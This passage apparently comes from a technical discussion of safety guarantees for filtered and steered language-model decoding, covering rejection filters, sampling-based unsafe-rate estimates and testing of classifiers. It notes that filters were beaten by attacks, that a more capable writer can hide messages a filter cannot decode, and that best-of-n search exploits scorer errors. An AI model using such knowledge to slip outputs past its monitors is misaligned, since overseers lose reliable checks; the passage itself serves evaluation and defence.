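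Any rejection filter that returns a refusal when it runs out of drafts can guarantee, without a theorem, that every output passes the classifier. A software fault can still break this guarantee, as when Anthropic's system sent tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. InferenceGuard's theorem also concerns this kind of guarantee, with the cost model as the classifier. It describes a way to meet the requirement without discarding complete drafts, but a program that only approximates the theorem's solution still needs a final check.

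Evidence that few outputs are unsafe comes from sampling and labelling. If people label 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find none unsafe, the true rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Redwood Research's estimate of 0.003% for its story filter was of this kind, and attacks on the filter showed that such a figure is a poor guide to the rate on different prompts. Even with the same prompts, the figure can become outdated if the operator raises n or the control strength, because the system then returns different texts and the classifier may overrate more of them.

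The calibration used for value-filtered decoding also assumes a known range of prompts, but it limits a different error. Calibrating on unsafe texts instead would limit how often the predictor misses an unsafe text written by the base model. That limit wouldn't apply to the steered system's output, because steering changes which texts the model writes.

The claim that no output is unsafe on any prompt is realistic only when a program can check the attribute exactly, such as the absence of a particular string, or when the system always returns the same refusal. In the first case, a text passes the classifier exactly when it has the attribute. Testing can't establish the claim for harm in general because there are far too many possible texts to check. Theoretical work also suggests that an efficient filter can't catch everything, because a writer with more computing power can hide a message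 that the filter can't decode.

Defenders of conditional guarantees can reply that it is still useful to know that every output passes the classifier, because any unsafe output must then be a text that the classifier wrongly accepted. Testers then need to examine only the classifier. They can run it on millions of stored texts without generating anything, search directly for unsafe texts that it accepts, and retrain or replace it without changing the base model. Without such a guarantee, they would have to investigate the base model, the predictor, the search and the control strength as possible causes of a failure.

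This is a good argument for a final check on finished text. It applies less well to steering without one, because an unsafe output could come from the predictor or the search as easily as from the classifier. Even with a final check, testing the classifier on ordinary text isn't enough. In the example with bluffs, the scorer misjudged about 1% of the base model's drafts but about 92% of the answers that best-of-256 returned. Testers therefore have to use texts from the complete system, run at the operator's intended settings.
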